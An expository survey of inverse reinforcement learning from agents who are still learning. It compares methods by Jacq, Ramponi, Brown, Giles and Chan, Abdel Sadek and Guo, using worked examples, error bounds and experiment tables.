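An observer who thinks the skier has finished learning will conclude that she likes the easy run best. With the KL term, every estimate is exactly 1.55 below the true value, so the differences between the estimates are right. The observer can then tell that the powder is best, even though the skier still takes the easy run 58% of the time.

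### When the observer sees only the moves

Bob can't see Alice's policies, only stretches of her play. Jacq and colleagues deal with this in four stages:

1. estimate each policy from its own stretch of play, as the one that makes the observed actions most probable, with a penalty for being too certain;
2. estimate how much each policy differs from the next in each state;
3. start with a reward that only imitates the last stretch, equal to the logarithm of the action probabilities;
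4. adjust that reward until it explains all the improvements at once, allowing a different shaping for each improvement.

The imitation stage is there because in large problems, without it, the search settled on rewards that failed in unfamiliar states.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid where the best policy scores 5.68. In one step of learning, the learner went from a random policy, which scored −19.7, to one that scored 0.72. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward function whose best policy also scored 5.68.

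The observer then received only 1,000 moves from each policy and the wrong value of α (0.7 instead of 0.3). Some of the learners also used algorithms that the model does not describe.

| How the learner improved | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement, as assumed | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
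| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of a random policy and the best one | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, though that gap is well within the variation between runs. The large gain in the last row is less surprising than it looks because every mixture already contained some of the best policy.

The harder tests used simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. On a scale where 0 is the first policy observed and 1 is the last, the observer scored 1.54 with a robot arm called Reacher, 1.40 with the two-legged HalfCheetah and 1.53 with the four-legged Ant. With the one-legged Hopper it scored −0.99, about as far below the first policy as the last policy was above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that Hopper fell over so often early in training that lying on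 the ground looked rewarding.

A score above 1 here means the inferred reward can lead to better performance than the learner had achieved. It does not mean the observer learns faster, because the observer began with a copy of the learner's last policy and then trained for another 2 million steps. Jacq and colleagues don't report how well the third stage's imitation reward works alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the series of improvements. They compare their scores with those of two standard IRL methods, which range from 0.80 to 1.15, but those figures come from other papers, where the demonstrator was nearly perfect and left little room for improvement.

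### Following the slope

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that neither people nor many learning algorithms improve at every step. Their method, LOGEL, assumes only that the learner changes her policy in the direction that seems, from her current policy, to increase her expected reward. If the change is too large, her policy may get worse.

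They describe her policy by a list of parameters, θ, and assume that her reward is a weighted sum of q known features of each situation, with unknown weights ω. A table of numbers, Gₜ, gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the total she collects of each feature. A step of gradient ascent is then

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = ηₜ Gₜ ω,

where ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. If the observer knows everything here except ω, and writes Δₜ for the change in the parameters, the weights that fit m steps best are

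ω̂ = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ).

This is ordinary least squares. It works if the steps, taken together, respond differently to each feature.

Ramponi and colleagues mention a driver learning a new circuit, who makes a good example. Suppose her policy has two parameters, her speed and her distance from the barrier, and she may care about two features, time saved and safety. One more unit of speed saves 4 units of time and costs 2 of safety. One more unit of distance loses 1 unit of time and adds 3 of safety. After a practice session with η = 0.1, her speed has fallen by 0.2 and her distance has grown by 0.8. The weights must therefore satisfy

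4ω₁ − 2ω₂ = −2 and −ω₁ + 3ω₂ = 8,

so ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 3. She cares three times as much about safety as about time. A driver who cared only about time would have sped up by 0.4 and moved 0.1 closer to the barrier.

In practice the observer has to estimate θ from the learner's actions and usually doesn't know the learning rates. LOGEL then alternates between two easy problems. It holds the learning rates fixed and finds ω by the formula above, then holds ω fixed and finds the best learning rate for each step,

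ηₜ = max(ε, (Gₜω)·Δₜ / |Gₜω|²),

and repeats until the numbers settle. Here ε is a small positive constant.

Because η is unknown, the observer can learn only the ratios between the weights, since doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates produces the same steps. The lower limit ε keeps the arithmetic stable and also rules out a driver who wanted the exact opposite and always moved toward lower reward. Without the limit, that driver would fit equally well, as in the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Requiring a positive learning rate means assuming that people change in the direction of what they want.

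### An error that more steps do not remove

The observer can only estimate Gₜ, from n trajectories (recorded runs) of each policy. With d parameters and q features, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the distance between the true weights and the estimate is at most a constant times

(M/λ) × √(dq log(2/δ) / 2n) × (√(log(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

M is a limit on the size of the entries in Gₜ, λ measures how clearly the data separate the features, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

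The number of learning steps, m, appears only in the first term of the last bracket. With 10 parameters and 5 features, increasing m from one to infinity reduces the bracket by 22%, from 9.05 to 7.07. Recording four times as many trajectories of each policy halves the entire bound.

The remaining error arises because noise in the explanatory variable pulls an estimate towards zero, a familiar problem in statistics. Suppose there is one parameter and one feature, the square of the true effect averages 4, and the observer's estimate of the effect has an error with variance 1. As the steps accumulate, the estimated weight approaches 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the true weight. Estimating the effect from five times as many trajectories would raise this to about 95%. With several features, the weights of those with the noisiest estimates tend to shrink most, so the ratios between the weights change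 too.

The bias hardly showed in Ramponi and colleagues' own test. They used a grid with five kinds of area, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 to the learner, and gave the observer the learner's true parameters but only five short trajectories per policy. The estimates became more accurate as the number of steps rose from 2 to 10, and they concluded that the bias did not affect the recovered weights. But a grid with five weights is a small test, and the bound allows larger errors in other settings.

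### The two methods compared

Another experiment in the same grid compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on four kinds of learner, and this time the observer also had to estimate the policies. LOGEL recovered the reward weights for all four, including learners that don't follow a gradient. The older method failed for the learner that follows a gradient, and needed more steps than LOGEL for two of the others.

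On the simulated robots, LOGEL found a good reward function for both Reacher and Hopper, while the older method failed again on both. But the comparison favored LOGEL. For Hopper, where the task is to move forward, its only features were the distance moved in one step and the squared size of the action. Since only the ratio between weights matters, LOGEL had to find one ratio and two signs, while the other method had to learn a neural network. Ramponi and colleagues argue that their features don't reproduce the true reward exactly, so the test still goes beyond LOGEL's assumptions, but choosing those features had already solved much of the problem.

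Both groups also chose which part of the learning the observer would see. Ramponi and colleagues used steps 10 to 20 because the earliest steps were too noisy. Jacq and colleagues used updates 10 to 20 for Reacher and 30 to 40 for HalfCheetah. Someone observing a person learn would not know in advance which weeks of practice to ignore.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, removed the need for known features. Their observer also assumes gradient steps, but represents the reward by a neural network. It estimates the learner's policies by pooling B consecutive trajectories, called a bundle, and treating them as the work of one policy. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ. If consecutive policies differ by at most ε′ in the probability of any set of actions, their bound on the squared error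 is

4γ(B − 1)ε′/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε′²(B − 1)²,

where T is the length of a trajectory and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. Without bundling, the bound is 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/T.

Bundling therefore helps only if the learner changes very slowly. With γ = 0.9, T = 100 and ln(|Π|/δ) = 10, a bundle of ten reduces the bound from 0.2 to about 0.07 if the probabilities shift by at most 0.01 percentage points per trajectory. If they shift by 0.1 percentage points, no bundle size reduces the bound. The office worker who gave up on cafe A after one bad coffee changes far too fast for bundling to help. Sivakumar and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the learning rate, and they tested the method only on simple motion-planning problems.

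The learner's preferences may also change while she learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a method that tracks a changing reward function in real time. The method is intended for machines, such as an adversary's radar that adapts to what it detects. The observer receives a noisy record of the gradients the learner follows, which nobody can get from watching a person.

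### Ranking behaviour by time

All these methods need a formula for how the learner changes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, need only a rough order from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward function under which the better of two trajectories has the higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two trajectories, the model gives the probability that the second is better as

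exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and training adjusts the rewards to make the given order as probable as possible. A reward function that values everything equally, which fits any behaviour in ordinary IRL, does badly here because it gives every pair a probability of one half.

Usually a person or a score provides the ranking of trajectories. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking a learner's trajectories by when they were produced in training, assuming that later ones are better. They recorded a PPO learner every five training steps, kept sets of its poor trajectories, inferred a reward from them, and trained a new policy on that reward. The table shows how far each robot moved.

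| Robot and set of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
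| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking the demonstrations by time produced a policy better than the best demonstration in seven of eight cases, and better than the policy from ranking by true score in four. For these learners, knowing when a demonstration was made was about as useful as knowing its score. In the eighth case, the larger set for Ant, both rankings produced a policy far worse than the best demonstration.

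Ramponi and colleagues included the time-ranked version in their comparison. It recovered a good reward for Hopper but not for Reacher, while the method of Jacq and colleagues had the opposite results.

A reward inferred by ranking behavior by time favors whatever increases with practice, whether or not the learner wants it. A guitarist may play more accurately each month but also slouch more, and the order of her recordings doesn't distinguish the two. Methods that model each learning step can in principle tell them apart, because slouching would have to raise her reward to explain why she does more of it. But these methods would also be misled if she slouches out of habit.

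*Rank-Then-Act* (2026) learns from order in time on a smaller scale, treating later frames in recordings of an expert as further progress. One test joined forward and reversed pieces of a recording, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. When the method scored progress over windows of three to five seconds, the accumulated reward correctly levelled off or fell during this cycle. Because the expert is no longer learning, the order of the frames shows only how far the task has advanced.

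### People who get worse before they improve

The methods differ mainly in how regular they expect learning to be.

| Method | What it assumes about each change | What the reward can be |
|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | The new policy is the best soft improvement on the last | Any function of state and action |
| Ramponi and colleagues | The learner moves uphill, in steps of any length | A weighted sum of known features |
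| Sivakumar and colleagues | She moves uphill in small steps of known size | Any function of the state reached |
| Brown and colleagues | Later behaviour is usually better | Any function of the state |

Ramponi and colleagues cite evidence that human learning resembles a gradient method, but say that people's mistakes can make their progress uneven. LOGEL allows for a learner who moves in the right direction but goes too far. People also do worse on purpose. A golfer who changes her grip may play badly for a month because she expects to play better afterwards, and a newcomer to a city may eat several bad meals to find the good restaurants.

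Suppose the driver cares only about time, but spends one session driving slowly and well away from the barrier to learn the corners. Her speed falls by 0.2 and her distance grows by 0.8, as before. LOGEL again infers that she values safety three times as much as time, this time wrongly. More sessions would help if she soon sped up again, since the estimate pools all the steps, but with a short record the observer will mistake exploration for a preference.

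Ranking by time is less strict, because only most pairs need to be in the right order. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs on the Hopper task. Twelve practice sessions make 66 pairs. If the golfer improves steadily except that her fifth and sixth sessions are worse than all of the first four, 8 pairs are in the wrong order, or 12%. If her seventh session is also worse than the first four, 12 pairs are in the wrong order, or 18%.

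That threshold is probably too generous for a real slump. Brown and colleagues created their errors by swapping trajectories that were next to each other in quality, so most of the wrongly ordered pairs were nearly equal. Because of the slump, the golfer's worst rounds rank above some much better ones, and a reward function trained on that order would favour whatever she was doing wrong.

All the learners in these experiments were algorithms. Brown and colleagues used recordings of people playing video games and, separately, people's judgements of which recording was better, but they ranked the human recordings by score. None of the tests followed a person through weeks of practice, so the effect of human slumps on these methods can so far only be calculated.

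## When a learner reveals more than an expert

The methods that follow a learner from one policy to the next need many recorded runs of each policy, but a learner's reaction to a single outcome can also be informative. If a newcomer to a restaurant tries the fish and never orders it again, she probably didn't like it. A regular who orders the lamb every time reveals only that she likes the lamb best.

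In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out that Stuart Russell raised this possibility when he introduced IRL to AI researchers in 1998, asking whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Giles and Chan tested the idea in simulation by comparing how much an observer could find out from learners and from an expert. Their expert was a Boltzmann chooser who knew the rewards and the dynamics and kept the same policy throughout.

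### One simulated learner for each candidate

The observer again keeps a simulated learner for every candidate reward function, scores each one by how well she predicts the next trajectory, and then lets her learn from the rewards it would have brought her. She updates her estimates by the rule

Q̂(s, a) ← (N × Q̂(s, a) + y) / (N + 1).

N is the number of times she had already taken action a in state s, and y is her latest evidence of what the action is worth, so each estimate is a running average. All estimates start at zero, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with Q̂ in place of Q. Giles and Chan used three kinds of learner, which differ only in y:

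- For a Direct Evaluation learner, y is the total discounted reward she collected from that move to the end of the trajectory.
- For a Q-learner, y is the reward for that move plus γ times her current estimate of what the next state is worth.
- A TD(λ) learner blends the two. She is a Q-learner at λ = 0 and a Direct Evaluation learner at λ = 1.

Simulating such a learner takes less computation than simulating an expert, because the learner only updates a table and the observer doesn't have to solve a planning problem.

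### Apples and bananas

The simplest example in the paper has two actions, which we can picture as buttons on a vending machine. Button A gives an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana with probability ε, and button B does the reverse. The demonstrator prefers one of the fruits, and the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely. Suppose her favourite is worth 1 to her and the other fruit −1, β = 2, and she presses a button twice.

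A learner's first press is a coin toss and carries no information. Say she presses A and a banana drops out. If she likes bananas, her estimate for A is now 1 and her estimate for B is still 0, so she presses A again with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. If she likes apples, her estimate for A is −1 and she presses it again only 12% of the time. Either way, her second press points to the right fruit with probability 88%. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, and this press carries

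1 + 0.88 log₂ 0.88 + 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The calculation doesn't involve ε. However rarely A delivers a banana, she reacts to the one she got.

An expert doesn't react to the fruit at all, because she already knows the odds. She expects 1 − 2ε from the button for her favourite and −(1 − 2ε) from the other, so she presses the button for her favourite with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−4(1 − 2ε))).

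This is 92% at ε = 0.2 and 69% at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the buttons are equally good, so she presses them equally often whichever fruit she likes.

| ε | Expert, two presses | Learner, if the observer sees the fruit | Learner, if the observer sees only the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

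The learner reveals more than the expert once ε exceeds about 0.32. At ε = 0.4, an expert would have to press about six times to reveal as much as the learner's second press.

At ε = 0.5, the learner's choices reveal her preferences only because she is wrong about the machine. The buttons make no difference, but when she presses A and gets a fruit she likes, she presses A again as if it had produced the fruit. If she knew the buttons made no difference, she would press at random like the expert.

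### Four rewards that an expert cannot tell apart for us

Giles and Chan also built a problem with four states and three actions so that an expert's behaviour would give no information about which of four reward functions it had. They made three of the reward functions by shaping the first, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had shown to leave the best policy unchanged. Shaping also leaves a Boltzmann expert's choice probabilities unchanged, so an observer of the expert stays at 25% for each reward, however long they watch. When the observer watched a Direct Evaluation learner with β = 5, the probability of the true reward converged to 1 within 500 trajectories.

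The two cafes show how a learner can reveal more than an expert. Suppose A and B are worth either 1 and 0 to the office worker, or 3 and 2. An expert behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose instead that she is a learner with β = 1 and both estimates at zero, and she happens to try B first. If B is worth 0, her estimates are still equal and she goes back to B half the time, but if B is worth 2, she goes back 88% of the time.

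This works only because the observer knows the learner's estimates started at zero. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proved that a Q-learner who receives shaped rewards makes the same choices as one who receives the original rewards but starts from different estimates. In the cafe example, a worker who loves both cafes and starts with estimates of zero behaves exactly like one who finds them mediocre but expected them to be awful (rewards of 1 and 0, with estimates starting at −2). An observer who also had to infer the starting estimates could not tell these two workers apart.

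Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning and extends to related methods. With Direct Evaluation, the shaping terms cancel in the same way except for a remainder at the end of each trajectory. So the four-state result probably depends almost entirely on the known starting point, and a real person's expectations are about as hard to observe as her preferences.

Confusing the four rewards does no harm in the environment where the observer watched her, since they all recommend the same behaviour. It matters if the observer wants to use the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics, because Giles and Chan's shaped rewards depend on the old transition probabilities. The alternative is to watch an expert in a second environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer chooses which environments to show the expert to minimise the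 number of demonstrations needed. This avoids assumptions about what the person expected at the start, but it requires being able to change the environment.

### A grid with a hole in it

The next test used a 5 × 5 grid with one hole and two reward cells. Each reward cell was worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave 25 candidate reward functions. With probability ε, a move went at a right angle to the intended direction. Giles and Chan ran 150 simulations and averaged the results over ε = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The Q-learner was more informative than the expert at β = 2, but less informative at β = 10.

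As noise in the environment (ε) rose, the expert's behaviour became less informative, as it did with the fruit. The Direct Evaluation learner's behaviour stayed about as informative as before, and the Q-learner's became more informative. Giles and Chan suspect that noise slows the Q-learner down and so makes her change her behaviour more often.

They then generated random problems with three to six states, two actions and 16 candidate rewards. Any one trajectory from the Q-learner revealed less than one from the expert, but her trajectories together revealed more than the expert's in every setting, usually within the first 30. An expert shows the best route every time, so further trajectories eventually add little information. A learner's choices show how she valued her most recent experiences, including those on routes an expert would never take.

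This also explains an odd result in the random problems, where a higher β made single trajectories more informative but generally reduced the total information. A demonstrator who almost never errs shows clearly which route is best but very little about how bad the others are.

### Taking a learner for an expert

These comparisons assume that the observer has the right model of the demonstrator. The wrong model can reverse the inference. Suppose that the demonstrator presses A, gets a banana and presses A again, with ε = 0.2. An observer who thinks the demonstrator is an expert will be 99% sure that she likes apples, because she pressed the apple button twice. An observer who thinks the demonstrator is a learner will be 88% sure that she likes bananas, because she returned to the button that gave her one.

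In the grid, an observer who mistook a Q-learner for an expert gave the true reward an average probability barely above the 4% they started with, even after 181 trajectories. Mistaking an expert for a Q-learner was about as bad. Because these figures are averages, the observer may well have been sure of a wrong answer in most runs rather than undecided.

The errors were worst in the earliest trajectories. As the learner improved, she behaved more like the expert the observer assumed she was, so her later trajectories were easier to interpret correctly. But Bayes' rule still counts the misleading early evidence, so the observer's answer doesn't change until correct evidence outweighs it.

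Researchers often let people practise a task before recording them, and Giles and Chan see this result as a justification for doing so. But trajectories from the Direct Evaluation learner were most informative near the beginning, when she had so few experiences that the observer could tell which one she was reacting to. Discarding the practice runs avoids errors if the observer would misread them, but otherwise it loses useful evidence.

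An observer doesn't need to know the exact learning rule. Giles and Chan varied both the λ of a TD(λ) learner and the λ that the observer assumed. When the learner's λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward at least 20% probability for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8. The observer did about as badly as one who took her for an expert only when the two values were far apart. So recognising that she is learning seems to matter much more than knowing exactly how she learns. This is encouraging, although 20% is still far from certainty, and the observer always had the correct β.

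### Other imperfect demonstrators

People with fixed biases can also be more informative than an expert. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such people on a similar grid. In one example, one reward cell is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person heads for the 4 in both cases, but a short-sighted person, who looks only five steps ahead, goes to the nearer cell only if it is worth 1, which reveals its value.

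They found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars, with four candidate reward functions (2 bits of uncertainty). A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, and one who planned five steps ahead revealed 0.8 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards and revealed almost nothing.

Not every bias helped, and most helped only at certain strengths. An observer who wrongly assumed a Boltzmann chooser could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better, which agrees with the result for λ.

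Someone who is rational but uncertain can be informative for a similar reason. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared, so that decision reveals nothing about how the official weighs public health against freedom. Her decision about an untested traveller with a few symptoms does reveal something. If she quarantines people with a 30% chance of being infected and releases those with a 20% chance, the lowest risk at which she would quarantine someone lies between the two. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of decisions about travellers known to be infected or healthy would locate it.

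### What the observer has to know

Giles and Chan studied only simulated learners. With a real person, they would not have known the true reward or the true learning rule, so they could not have scored the observer's answer. Real people also learn in ways that a table of averages leaves out. Someone who dislikes one fish dish will probably avoid the next, but the simulated learner has a separate estimate for each action in each state, and trying one action does not directly change her estimates of the others in that state.

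The sets of candidate rewards were small, with 2, 4, 16 or 25 members, because the observer calculated the exact probability of each candidate. A grid with ten reward cells, each with five possible values, would need about 9.8 million simulated learners. Giles and Chan leave approximate methods for larger problems to future work, along with observers who must also infer the learning rule.

The observer also saw everything that happened to the learner. In the grid, the observer knew which cell she reached after every move, and could work out what she would have received there under each candidate reward. If the fruit is out of sight, a second press of A may mean that she liked the apple she probably got or the banana she might have got. At ε = 0.4, that press then gives the observer 0.02 bits of information instead of 0.47, as the last column of the fruit table shows. The film service is closer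 to this case. Guo and colleagues show that an observer can still infer the rewards in a bandit problem from choices alone if the learner explores in a suitable way and the observer knows her method.

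## What a bandit player's choices alone can reveal

Giles and Chan's observer could see everything that happened to the learner. Often an observer sees only which arm the learner plays in each round and doesn't know how she decides when to explore. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove theorems about what such an observer can conclude under a general assumption about how she learns. They ran no experiments.

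In this bandit problem, each arm gives a fixed reward that the learner sees but the observer doesn't. In each round t, the observer estimates the true reward function R* as Rₜ, using only the learner's earlier choices.

### Two learners and three measures of error

The first is a no-regret learner, whose total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The observer assumes nothing else about her.

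The second is a Boltzmann learner, who applies the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β to her current estimate of the rewards, R̂ₜ. Her estimates have to approach the truth, in the sense that

Σ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where the sum runs over all T rounds and f again grows more slowly than T.

The observer's error also adds up over the rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure it in three ways:

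| Measure | What it adds in round t | What the observer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | How much worse the arm that Rₜ ranks first is than the best arm | The best arm |
| KL distance | The KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for Rₜ and R* | The gaps between all the arms |
| Largest error | The biggest difference between Rₜ and R* on any arm | Every reward |

The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T, because the average error per round then falls to zero.

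### Copying the last choice

The best arm of a no-regret learner is easy to track. In each round, the observer gives a reward of 1 to the arm she has just played and 0 to all the others. The arm that this estimate ranks first in round t is the one she played in round t − 1, so the observer loses in round t exactly what she lost in the round before. Only the first round needs a blind guess, which costs at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best-response distance is therefore at most

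1 + f(T).

The observer's error is at most the learner's regret plus 1, so if her regret is 9, the error is at most 10. With several states, the observer copies her last action in each state, and the error is at most her regret plus the number of states.

This is imitation rather than inference. A film service could do the same by recommending whatever genre the user watched last, without learning anything about how much she likes the others. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) scores its observer similarly, by the regret of the observer's predictions under the agent's own valuation.

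For the other two measures, the largest error and the KL distance, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method works for every no-regret learner. Suppose there are two arms and the learner plays arm 1 in every round. Her regret is zero if the arms are worth 1/2 each, and also if arm 1 is worth 1 and arm 2 is worth 0. The observer sees the same choices in both cases and so has to give the same estimates. The two reward functions differ by 1/2 on each arm, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 on average over the two cases. Over T rounds, the largest error therefore adds up to at least T/4 in at least one case, however large T is. The same problem arises with the KL distance. With β = 1, the Boltzmann policy plays arm 1 half the time in the first case and 73% of the time in the second, and no single estimate can match both.

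This learner would do very badly if arm 2 were better, but she still counts as no-regret because the definition Abdel Sadek and colleagues use depends only on her regret under the actual rewards. A stricter definition, requiring no regret under any rewards, wouldn't let the observer infer more. A learner could try every arm once and then always play the best one. Since each arm always gives the same reward, her regret would never exceed the sum of the gaps between the best arm and the others, whatever the rewards are. Her choices would still show only which arm is best. To find out more, the observer would need to know something else about her or be able to intervene, for instance by offering her the other arms again.

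### Averaging the choices of a Boltzmann learner

A Boltzmann learner keeps playing every arm, and she plays worse arms less often. The observer can therefore use the share of rounds in which she has played each arm so far, pₜ(a), as an estimate of her choice probabilities, and find the rewards that would produce them:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × (ln pₜ(a) − the average of ln pₜ over all arms).

As with the two cafes, the choices can't reveal an amount added to every arm's reward, and they reveal the size of the gaps between rewards only if the observer knows β. The formula therefore takes β as known and makes the rewards add up to zero. Suppose β = 1 and the learner has played three arms 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The logarithms of these shares are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which average −1.34. Subtracting the average from each gives estimated rewards of 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

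Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − ε, the error in round t is at most

(2 / (β κₜ)) × √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1 / κₜ) × f(t − 1) / (t − 1).

K is the number of arms. κₜ is the smallest number among the observed shares and the probabilities with which the learner would play each arm if she knew the true rewards. The bound applies only once she has played every arm. The first term covers chance variation in her choices, and the second covers errors in her estimates. If f(t) is √t, the total error grows roughly in proportion to √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

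The guarantee is weak for records of ordinary length. With three arms, β = 1, κₜ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the bound on the error is about 1.2 after 10,000 rounds, while the best and worst arms in the example differ by 1.8. After a million rounds the bound is about 0.13. The actual error is probably much smaller, since chance variation in a 10% share of the choices over 10,000 rounds changes the share's logarithm by only about 0.03.

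The bound also depends on how often the learner errs. If two arms are worth 0 and 1, the factor 2/(βκ) is about 7 at β = 1, where she plays the worse arm 27% of the time. At β = 5 she plays it 0.7% of the time, and the factor is about 60. A very small β also makes the bound worse, because her choices then hardly depend on the rewards.

### Where the information comes from

This estimate takes no account of her learning, because it depends only on the totals and would be the same if the record were shuffled. Her early choices, made on poor estimates, only add error. Suppose the learner in the example first plays at random for 300 rounds and then settles into her shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. After 3,000 rounds the estimated rewards are 0.72, 0.09 and −0.81, so the observer still thinks the arms are more alike than they are. If the observer had ignored the first 300 rounds, the estimates would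 have been right apart from chance. For Giles and Chan's Direct Evaluation learner, the early choices were the most informative, but their observer knew how she updated her estimates and could see what she was reacting to.

*Inverse Contextual Bandits Without Rewards* presents a method for choices that come with information about each case, such as a patient's symptoms. The observer discards the early choices and imitates the rest. Discarding more removes more misleading choices but leaves fewer to imitate. The error of the resulting decisions can fall at a rate of about 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. This bound applies to the quality of the decisions and doesn't imply that the observer has found the rewards.

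The averaging estimate is possible because the Boltzmann learner never stops making mistakes. In the example, she loses about 0.387 per round even after she has learned the rewards perfectly. Her regret grows in proportion to T, so she is not a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann choice could model exploration if β grew without limit over time. She would then choose the worse arms less and less often, κₜ would fall towards zero, and the guarantee would weaken or disappear.

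They leave the other two measures open for this learner, but conjecture that some method keeps the total KL divergence within a constant times β√(KT), and that a similar limit holds when there are several states. Their bound already gives a weaker guarantee. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the arm the observer ranks first is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. Both totals therefore grow more slowly than T once the learner has played every arm. The conjectured limit would be stronger because it doesn't depend on how rarely she plays the worst arm.

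### Counting how often a player tries a worse arm

Guo and colleagues give the observer more to work with by assuming that they know the player's exploration rule. Their main example is the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), a standard method for bandits whose payoffs vary by chance. The player keeps the average payoff of each arm and adds a bonus of

C = √(2 ln T / n),

where n is the number of times she has played that arm and T is the total number of rounds. She then plays the arm with the highest sum. The bonus is large for an arm she has rarely tried, so she goes back to it from time to time even if its average is poor.

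Suppose the worse of two arms pays less than the better one by Δ on average. She returns to it only when its bonus makes up for the gap, so its bonus ends up close to Δ. Setting √(2 ln T / n) equal to Δ gives

n ≈ 2 ln T / Δ².

An observer can estimate how much worse one arm is from how often the player has tried it, without seeing any payoffs. With T = 10,000, 2 ln T is 18.4, so the gap is about 0.5 if she has tried the worse arm 74 times and about 0.2 if she has tried it 460 times.

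This rule of thumb ignores the bonus of the better arm, which is small but not zero. Guo and colleagues correct for it by looking at the last time the player tried the worse arm before returning to the better one. When she chose the worse arm, its average plus its bonus was at least as high as the other's. When she next chose the better arm, the reverse was true, although she had played the worse arm only once more in between. So the difference between the two averages must have been almost equal to the difference between the two bonuses at that moment. The estimated gap is therefore

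Δ̂ = C(worse arm) − C(better arm).

The observer can calculate both bonuses from the counts, taking the most frequently played arm to be the best. If the last try of the other arm came near the end of the 10,000 rounds, 74 tries imply a gap of 0.46 and 460 tries imply a gap of 0.16. A player facing true gaps of 0.5 and 0.2 would make about 62 and 310 tries. Correcting for the best arm's bonus matters more when the gap is small.

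The gap implied by a given number of tries depends on the player's rule. Guo and colleagues also study successive elimination, in which the player tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average falls two bonuses below the best. If this player drops an arm after 74 tries, the implied gap is about 1.0, twice as large as for the UCB player. The observer might be able to tell the two players apart, since the UCB player keeps returning to the worse arm, while the successive-elimination player never tries an arm again after dropping it.

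The observer can infer the ratios between the gaps without knowing the exact size of the bonus. A player whose bonuses are half the usual size tries each inferior arm about a quarter as often, so an observer who assumes the usual bonus will think every gap is twice as large as it is. The observer can still correctly conclude that one arm falls short of the best by twice as much as another.

### How accurate the estimate can be

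Guo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any player and any method of estimation. If the player tries a worse arm n times on average, no method can guarantee an average error below

1 / (16√n)

on that arm's reward (or 1/16, if n is less than 1). This would be true even if the observer saw all the payoffs, because an arm that she has tried n times has produced only n payoffs to learn from. For UCB and successive elimination, the average error of their estimates is at most a constant times

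√(ln(n√K) / n).

Apart from constants and the logarithm, the two limits agree, so hiding the payoffs costs the observer surprisingly little when they know the rule.

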